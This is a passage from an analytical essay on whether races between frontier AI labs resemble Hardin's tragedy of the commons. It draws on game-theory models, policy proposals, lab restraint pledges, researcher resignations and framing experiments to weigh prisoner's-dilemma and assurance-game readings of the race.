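A widely read early source is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. It collects examples of "multipolar traps", in which competitors sacrifice something they all value because whoever doesn't will fall behind. One example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, and a filter that stops the waste costs its owner $300 a month. An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1, while the thousand farms together lose $1,000. Hardin's herdsman faces the same problem, but Alexander's figures illustrate it better because the total damage exceeds the private gain. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain such traps, and that technology would weaken all three. He also hoped that a superintelligence, an AI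 far more capable than people, could end the traps if it shared human values.

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) apply Hardin's phrase to ethical guidelines for AI research. Everyone gains if all developers follow the guidelines, but each developer can save effort by ignoring them, and usually nobody enforces them. The shared resource is something like safe and responsible development.

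More recent writers apply the same reasoning to other things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, is concerned with human survival. It describes developers who fear a catastrophe and race anyway as "stuck in a collective action problem". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, is mainly about time. The signatories wanted society to have the option of slowing down to deal with new risks, and said that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a shared danger. Each lab gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the risk that its speed adds.

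Public trust would fit Hardin's pasture better than any of these. An accident at one company makes people warier of all of them, and trust, like grass, can be depleted and recover. But the people most worried about AI races fear something worse than a loss of trust.

### The parts compared

Economists call something a "common-pool resource" if it is hard to keep people from using it and each person's use leaves less for the rest. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to training data, computing capacity and the trained parameters of models, which people could share and manage as villagers managed an alp. Economists would call human survival a public good instead, because one person's survival leaves no less of it for anyone else. Time to prepare is closer to a common-pool resource, since a lab that brings a dangerous system forward by a month takes that month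 from everyone. The shared danger Gan describes is more like the pollution in Hardin's essay, because the labs add to it.

The number of herders in an AI race depends on which developers one counts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Far fewer companies are at the frontier, and Gan's main example has three labs.

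The number of developers matters less if only the leader is dangerous. On a pasture, every animal eats grass, whoever owns it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that the danger depends only on the most advanced technology anyone has built, so a rival close behind adds nothing to it. Gan assumes that every lab's research adds some. *Triple Risk* also raises the possibility of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone and might cause a disaster alone. That would be unlike the fells in Eskdale, which one greedy farmer could not have ruined by himself.

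The law lets anyone enter the race, but entering is expensive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the cost of training a new frontier model keeps rising, which shuts out most newcomers much as the price of winter hay shut out poor villagers. American export controls on advanced chips come closest to a rule about who may enter. Neither barrier reliably keeps competitors out. In July 2026 Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were closing the gap with the American labs.

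Hardin's corrected argument applies to an *unmanaged* commons, so it matters whether AI development has rules. By late 2026 it had several binding ones:

- **European Union:** since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.
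- **California:** since January 2026 a state law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
- **South Korea:** the AI Basic Act, which includes safety duties for very large models, took effect in January 2026.
- **China:** since 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public have had to follow content and security rules, and many have to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment.

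Because of these laws, "unmanaged" is the wrong word for the AI race. But the laws resemble the rules of a manor that inspects animals for disease and lets each man graze as many as he likes. None of them contains anything like a stint, since none limits how fast a company may advance or how much computing power it may use to do so.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same gap. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention speed. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says the American administration wants to shield the industry from hard regulation and stop individual states from regulating AI.

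The labs could in principle set their own limit, as the fishermen of Alanya did, but they face a legal obstacle the fishermen didn't. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, reports that frontier labs want to work together to prevent a catastrophe but fear liability under competition law. An agreement among rival companies to slow down would resemble a stint, such as nine herders agreeing to graze six animals each, but a court may treat it as a cartel.

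A bigger problem for the comparison is that a pasture deteriorates gradually, while an AI catastrophe could come without visible damage beforehand. Törbel's cattle owners could taste the effects of overgrazing in their cheese, and Feeny and colleagues expected Hardin's herdsmen to call a meeting after several bad years. A lab that takes a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe and avoids it sees no damage at all. Fudenberg and Koh describe the disaster as striking when the technology crosses an unknown threshold. The nine herders would be in the same position if some unknown number of animals would kill the grass permanently. Smaller accidents might warn people as bad years warn herders, but only if people read them as signs of a larger one.

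The harm also reaches many more people. In Hardin's example the herdsmen share the whole loss, so an agreement among them would take all of it into account. An AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people who don't own or run a lab.

The labs' leaders would die in a disaster too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but not nearly enough. Judging by the small risks people accept for money, Americans value their own lives at roughly $10 million each. A purely selfish executive would count a disaster as a loss of about that much, plus the company. At the same rate, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. Even under a perfect agreement, the labs could therefore accept far more risk than everyone else would want. Gan makes a similar caveat about the paper's common rule, which maximises the labs' own payoffs.

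### The prize

A herder on Hardin's pasture gains from the grass an extra cow eats, and he doesn't care whether his herd is larger than his neighbour's. Competitors in an AI race, however, care a great deal about being ahead. Chatham House describes the expected prize in the contest between the United States and China as a strategic advantage that no rival could match.

Of the earlier cases, the American oil fields are the most like an AI race, because the oil belonged to whoever pumped it out first. But each barrel was a separate small prize. The nuclear arms race, which Hardin's essay mentions on its first page, is a better parallel.

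*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing for the prize of building the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

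A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is that if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. Since it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, it counts that cost as *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

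*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The 1/*n* is Hardin's fraction. If every team cuts its safety by *ε*, a disaster becomes more likely by the whole of *ε*, but each team counts only its share. The model therefore does contain a commons. It also contains *e*, and when *e* is 0 the teams take full precautions however many of them there are. (Pooling has the same effect on grass. If the nine herders put all their earnings into one fund and split it equally, they would stop at 50 animals.)

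A small lead can decide an AI race, but it has no such effect on the pasture. Limiting the pasture to two users nearly solves Hardin's problem. In the earlier example, two independent herders would keep about 67 animals and still get 89 per cent of what the pasture could yield, because each man's extra animals do so much harm to his own herd. Limiting an AI race to two teams doesn't solve its problem, and the teams may do far worse than the herders. When *µ* is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, so being slightly faster decides the race and both teams drop all precautions.

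Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with the maximum enmity of 1 when *µ* is 2. At that value, the range of possible capability is twice the lead a team can gain by abandoning every precaution.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
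| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, but not when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high. In that case, only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that information about other teams can increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Counting helped on a common, and Eskdale's pounders did it twice a winter. But they were checking whether people had kept to a limit, while the teams in the model learn who is ahead in a race with no limit.

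In most later models, a race becomes more dangerous as competitors are added. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. In Gan's model the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

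Gan also tries to measure how much of the problem comes from the prize and how much from the shared danger. This comes closest to directly answering whether a race is a commons. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on reaching the second kind of AI. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third if all three are tied.

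| | Speed helps to win the prize | Speed doesn't affect who wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each lab counts a third of the danger its research adds | 75% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all of the danger its research adds | 33% | 6% |

The top left figure is the risk of catastrophe in an ordinary race, and the bottom right is the risk if one rule sets the pace for every lab. The top right figure is the risk without the prize, when only Hardin's problem remains, and it is just double the lowest risk. The two causes multiply each other's effects, so the prize's share of the extra risk depends on which cause is removed first. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 per cent of the extra risk to the prize. If an ordinary race carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, the prize's share falls to 44 per cent, and the shared danger accounts for most of the rest.

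These percentages are less reliable than they look. The 75 per cent and the race's 18-month length come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't estimates of the real risk. Gan also sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the labs race as fast as the example assumes, so "the prize" is partly a label for whatever the shared danger can't explain. Still, it would be hard to produce a race anywhere near that fast from the herdsman's calculation alone.

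*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which people took risks without a commons. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that fell only on the person who chose it. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour still pushed participants towards unsafe choices. Hardin argued that people overuse a commons because each bears only a fraction of the harm he causes. That can't explain these choices, because each participant bore all of his own risk. However, players in a game have much less to lose than a company does.

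An AI race may also happen only once. Eskdale's court met every spring, and a man who cheated one year had to face the same neighbours the next. The unsigned web essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that the temptation to defect in a fishery weakens as people look further ahead, whereas a prize that ends the competition stays just as tempting. The argument depends on the prize being final. If customers can switch to a better model six months later, the labs will compete again many times.

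### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad a lab thinks losing would be. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would race whatever its rivals did. People who apply Hardin's metaphor to AI tend to assume that labs will behave this way, because his herdsman adds an animal whatever the others do.

In a hypothetical race between two labs, each lab can be careful or fast. Winning safely is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster is worth nothing to either lab. Disaster follows 10 per cent of careful wins and 30 per cent of fast ones. A fast lab beats a careful one nine times in ten, and if both labs make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

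If both labs are careful, each wins half the time and 90 per cent of wins are safe, so each can expect 45. A fast lab facing a careful rival wins 90 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of those wins are safe, so it can expect 63. These figures assume that the loser gains nothing from a rival's safe win. If the loser gains 80, because it also gets cures and cheaper goods and stays in business, each lab's expected value rises by 80 times the chance that the other wins safely.

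| Its own choice | Rival's choice | If a rival's safe win is worth 0 | If a rival's safe win is worth 80 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Careful | Careful | 45 | 81 |
| Fast | Careful | 63 | 70.2 |
| Careful | Fast | 9 | 59.4 |
| Fast | Fast | 35 | 63 |

The technology and the dangers are the same in both columns, and only the value to a lab of a rival's win differs. When a rival's win is worth nothing, a lab does better by being fast, whether its rival is careful (63 instead of 45) or fast (35 instead of 9). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs go fast and get 35, though both could have had 45 by being careful. When a rival's win is worth 80, a lab does better by matching its rival's choice. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the other will, and not otherwise.

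In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the enmity is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The dilemma becomes an assurance game once a rival's safe win is worth more than 50 to a lab, and above about 93 the lab should be careful whatever its rival does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that a firm might value a rival's safe win highly because arriving first may not be a great advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy on which the firm depends. A binding promise to share enormous profits would raise the value further. Governments may value a rival's safe win much less than companies do, since Chatham House says they see losing the race as an existential risk in itself.

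Greater danger can change the game too. If a rival's win is still worth 0 but 60 per cent of fast wins end in disaster, a lone fast lab gets only 36, less than the 45 it would get by staying careful. Two fast labs get 20 each, more than the 9 a lab gets for being careful alone. Even bitter rivals would then be in an assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this case about states that race to superintelligence, and calls the situation a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise say that the argument for racing depends on a prisoner's dilemma, and they deny that racing is in a country's own interest.

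*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result, that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. The catastrophe would hit all the players equally, so it cancels out when each decides on its timing. In the example, this would be right if a careful win were just as likely to end in disaster as a fast one, because a higher risk would then shrink every figure in the table by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. The disagreement is partly about whether care makes AI safer. If it does, a lab that hurries raises its own risk of catastrophe, and the danger no longer cancels out.

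In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. While the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The firms can therefore start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and end in an assurance game as the technology becomes more dangerous.

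An assurance game can still end badly. With a rival's win worth 80, a lab should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to be careful too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see immediately when a rival stops will both stop by a definite point. They may race until disaster strikes if they learn of a stop slowly, or if each suspects that the other would not stop under any circumstances. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm a rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

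Outsiders can't easily tell which game the labs are in. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would back a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, since players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone and gave each of them 45 instead of 35. Nobody asked what a lab would do if its rivals paused and it could carry on unnoticed, which is where the two games differ.

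Another kind of evidence is whether the labs lobby for limits on all of them. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to make such limits possible, but its signatories are employees, and the companies themselves may want something else. The labs' conduct is even weaker evidence. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would come even without him. If his rivals won't slow down, going fast is the better choice in both columns of the table, so racing doesn't show that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

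## What Hardin's assumptions do to arguments about AI races

In an assurance game, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and it forms that expectation partly from what people say about the race. Someone who calls AI development a tragedy of the commons may adopt, along with the herdsman's calculation, Hardin's assumptions that ruin is inevitable, that one person's restraint is futile, that only private ownership or state coercion can help, and that all users are equally to blame. Events in the AI industry in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to all four assumptions.

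### Whether the race must end in ruin

Hardin chose the word "tragedy" because it suggests inevitability. He quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote that the essence of tragedy lies in "the solemnity of the remorseless working of things".

Some people in AI labs see their own industry this way. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, said that others had stayed out of a kind of fatalism, accepting that the race was happening and trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, quotes Coxon in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) and rejects the fatalism.

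Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects only part of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because careful training, testing and security can make the risk very small. He wants the race to go more slowly, but he doesn't expect anyone to end it. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

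Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned early on that talk of a race carries risks in addition to the corner-cutting and conflict that an actual race could bring. In the earlier assurance game, for example, a lab should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 25 per cent likely to be careful too. Suppose the lab's estimate starts at 40 per cent, and a year of speeches about an unstoppable race lowers it to 20. Its best choice is now to go fast, although neither the technology nor the prize has changed. Its rival has heard the same speeches and also goes fast, which makes the speeches seem accurate. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference, because both labs would have raced anyway.

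Something similar happened with missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By autumn 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive to reach AGI first, and that American talk of such a drive could help provoke one. Chinese companies are competing, and Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. This is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which was about the Chinese government's aims.

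Fatalists can also point to nuclear history, but one failed agreement is poor evidence that no agreement is possible. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither it nor the Soviet Union would leave the race first. The two countries nevertheless signed the partial test ban in 1963.

### What one company's restraint achieves

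On Hardin's pasture, restraint by one herder is nearly futile. In the earlier example, nine herders keep ten animals each, for a herd of 90. If one of them cuts back to six, three of the others will each gain by adding an animal, and the herd will settle at 89. The restrained herder's animals will then be worth 66 in all instead of 100.

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had exercised some restraint of its own by delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to better secure the model's parameters and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American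 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the later stages anyway.

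Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. He suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better successors to itself. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, and Lifland gives figures for two earlier milestones.

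| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These are medians from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. They also depend on the wait applying throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

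The estimates give Hardin less support than they seem to, because they are small for a different reason. On the pasture, one man's restraint achieves little because his neighbours undo it, whereas Anthropic's six weeks achieve little mainly because Anthropic continues its own research. Gould and Bostock give a similar reason for the limited effect of waiting periods. Research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. A company that wanted to achieve more could stop more of its work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström objects that the restraint is too small, while Hardin thought any amount was pointless.

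No one yet knows how rivals will respond. Amodei expects good practices to spread, and he tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says other companies soon take an interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that this induces others to do the same.

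Another reader of StanislavKrym's post defended staying in the race with illustrative figures. In this example, the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if Anthropic gets there first and 60 per cent if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67 per cent while it races. If it drops out and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 60 per cent. But with one fewer strong rival, the remaining companies might take more care. If that raised their chance of a good outcome above 67 per cent, Anthropic should drop out. The argument for staying therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds up everyone else, which is Mowshowitz's point.

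### Whether careful people should leave

Individual researchers face the same choice as Anthropic. On 3 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Five days later, Bengio asked people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He granted that they have far more information and resources there than the public does, but thought their efforts weren't slowing the race enough.

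In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many AI company employees are held back from leaving by the worry that "less conscientious people take their place". This is close to Hardin's argument that appeals to conscience eliminate conscience, except that Hardin's process takes generations of births, while a company can replace its staff within months.

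But a careful person who leaves the race can still work on making AI safer, including by checking on those still racing. The passenger who gives up his seat in Hardin's lifeboat drowns, whereas Benton went to METR, which evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

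Staying has achieved something too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that after Coxon left, some important people who had stayed at Anthropic said publicly that they too feared the race could end in disaster. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, credits researchers inside OpenAI and Anthropic with reshaping both companies. Signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* have risen to 1,386, and the statement carries weight because the signatories work at the companies concerned.

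Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe how public attention surged within days of Coxon's resignation and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out that same week. He says he changed his mind partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer, so the resignation may have affected only the timing.

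Later resignations will probably attract less attention than Coxon's did. Bengio's plan would put more pressure on the companies if many people left together, because half a safety team is harder to replace than one member. But a mass departure would also do the most damage if the companies carried on, because fewer people inside would be left to notice when something went wrong.

### Licences, national projects and talks with China

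Both of Hardin's remedies put a resource under a single owner. As an essayist in The Point observes, they suited elites in both capitalist and communist countries.

Some proposals for AI follow the same pattern. In 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an international institution that alone could develop advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, though to win the race rather than end it. Papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) call traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and propose an "AI cartel", which would separate military from civilian uses.

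Fewer competitors would make the race safer in most of the models described earlier. But somebody has to choose the competitors, and on English commons established tenants generally made that choice. A licence that required developers to guard their AI models' parameters would shut out everyone who publishes them. Universities and small companies would lose out too, because they often build on those published models. Most countries have no frontier lab, and their people would share the danger without holding a licence or having a say in who got one.

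Other proposals limit what developers do without settling who owns AI. A waiting period works like the calendar at Laxton, where the common meadows opened on 1 August regardless of whose cattle were waiting. Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee. Their job would resemble that of Eskdale's pounders.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which is close to a stint, the limit on how many animals each commoner could graze. Amodei would instead let the government block a model whose safety had not kept up with its capabilities. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects endless disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure a model's risk well. A cap is easier to check, because inspectors can count computers, just as pounders could count sheep.

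Hardin was right that somebody has to penalise people who break these rules, and he could fairly call that coercion. But manor courts imposed penalties for centuries without selling or nationalising the common.

But no court has authority over both the United States and China. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries probably need a deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

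The talks of autumn 2026 produced much less. Around a state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included the point about military decisions.

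None of these announcements limits how fast either country may advance, how much computing power it may use or what it may train. A hotline lets the two governments talk after an accident, but it does not slow the race that makes an accident more likely. It can still be a first step toward limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later, though they had been negotiating over tests for years.

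### Who is to blame

Hardin's herdsmen all add animals for the same reason, and none has more influence than the others over the rules. Mildenberger objected that this picture hides who is responsible for climate change. He blamed powerful carbon-polluting interests, which had blocked reforms to protect their short-term profits and left ordinary people dependent on fossil fuels.

The objection fits AI even better in one way, because billions of people burn fuel but only a few companies train frontier models. Someone who pays for a chatbot helps fund the next model but has no control over how carefully the company trains it.

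Some of these companies and their investors also helped make the race seem necessary. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how the industry promoted the contest with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million that supported candidates opposed to strict AI rules.

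A company whose rivals force it to race has some excuse, as a herdsman does if his neighbours refuse to accept a limit on how many animals each may graze. The company has much less excuse if it campaigned against rules that would have restrained them all.

But the companies differ more than Mildenberger's polluters do. Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI, and he has now proposed limits on his own industry. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI development was out of control, and he says Altman and Amodei both gave very similar speeches on that occasion. He also says they have talked about the danger for years without doing enough about it. Benton, who worked at Anthropic, thinks the company has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck, and that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little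 on safety.

So the blame is unequal, although each company is under real pressure. This also affects the remedy, because a limit on perhaps a dozen AI developers would cover most of the danger, at least until many others can afford to build the same systems. If everyone were equally responsible, everyone would have to change, as Hardin thought all parents must.

### Whether a name changes what people do

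In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Liberman, Samuels and Ross had Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. They told some students it was called the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game", but the rules and payoffs were the same. About two-thirds of the first group cooperated in the opening round, compared with about a third of the second. Before the game, acquaintances of the students had picked out likely cooperators and likely defectors, but their predictions had almost no relation to how the students played. An experiment with trainee pilots in Israel gave a similar result.

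Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues found a similar effect in *Social Framing Effects* (2012). Players cooperated more when a game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". But the effect vanished when the players took turns and the second could see what the first had done. The name seems to have changed what players expected of their partners, not how much they wanted to cooperate.

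If AI labs behave similarly, calling their situation a tragedy would do the most harm when labs can't see whether a rival has slowed down, so better monitoring would reduce that harm.

Metaphors may also affect which policies people support. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in an imaginary city. Nearly three-quarters of those who read that crime was a beast proposed more policing or punishment, compared with about 55 per cent of those who read that it was a virus. More of the virus group suggested social reform. Few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them.

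This result has proved less reliable. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers described four follow-up experiments that included a version of the report without a metaphor. They found no effect of the metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, and found an effect again with updated materials. If metaphors change people's policy preferences, the effect is probably small and depends on the wording.

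None of these experiments used Hardin's phrase or asked about AI. Students playing for small sums know little about their partners, while the head of an AI company knows a lot about rival companies and has advisers to work out the payoffs. A label is more likely to influence voters and legislators, who have less information of their own.

### Other names for the problem

People who use Hardin's phrase "tragedy of the commons" can reply that it is now a neutral label, and few who hear it today are likely to think of birth permits. Economists had already described the problem before they adopted his phrase for it, and Gan's estimates of the danger would be the same under any other name.

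Banner's law class supports only part of this defence. The students never discussed population control, but they still learned from the essay to prefer private property. *Cold-War Commons* links that remedy to the Cold War, when outsiders came to see Soviet collective property as tragic, and privatisation became the Western answer afterwards. It warns that people could apply the same idea to future problems.

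Three other terms are available, and each fits a different part of an AI race.

| Term | What it describes | What it leaves out of an AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Open-access problem | Anyone may use a resource, without limit | The prize for being first, and the cost of entry |
| Race to the bottom | Competitors lower their standards to keep up with one another | The danger to people outside the competition |
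| Security dilemma | One state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond | Companies that want profits and customers |

"Open-access problem" is the closest term to what Hardin described, and it directs attention to the missing rules. But it would mislead people about AI, because a frontier lab needs billions of dollars and already has to obey some laws.

"Race to the bottom" works better for companies. The idea goes back at least to 1933, when the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described states competing for corporate business by weakening their company laws, a race he called "not of diligence but of laxity". Amodei uses the modern phrase for what commercial incentives do to AI safety. An advantage of the phrase is that it doesn't imply the bottom is inevitable, since the states could have agreed on a minimum standard or Congress could have set one.

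The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which states arm out of fear and so frighten one another. The term describes the AI race between the United States and China better than Hardin's pasture does, because herdsmen don't add cattle to defend themselves against their neighbours' cattle. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and neither side can tell whether the other is preparing to attack or defend. AI may meet both conditions, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own systems or break into someone else's.
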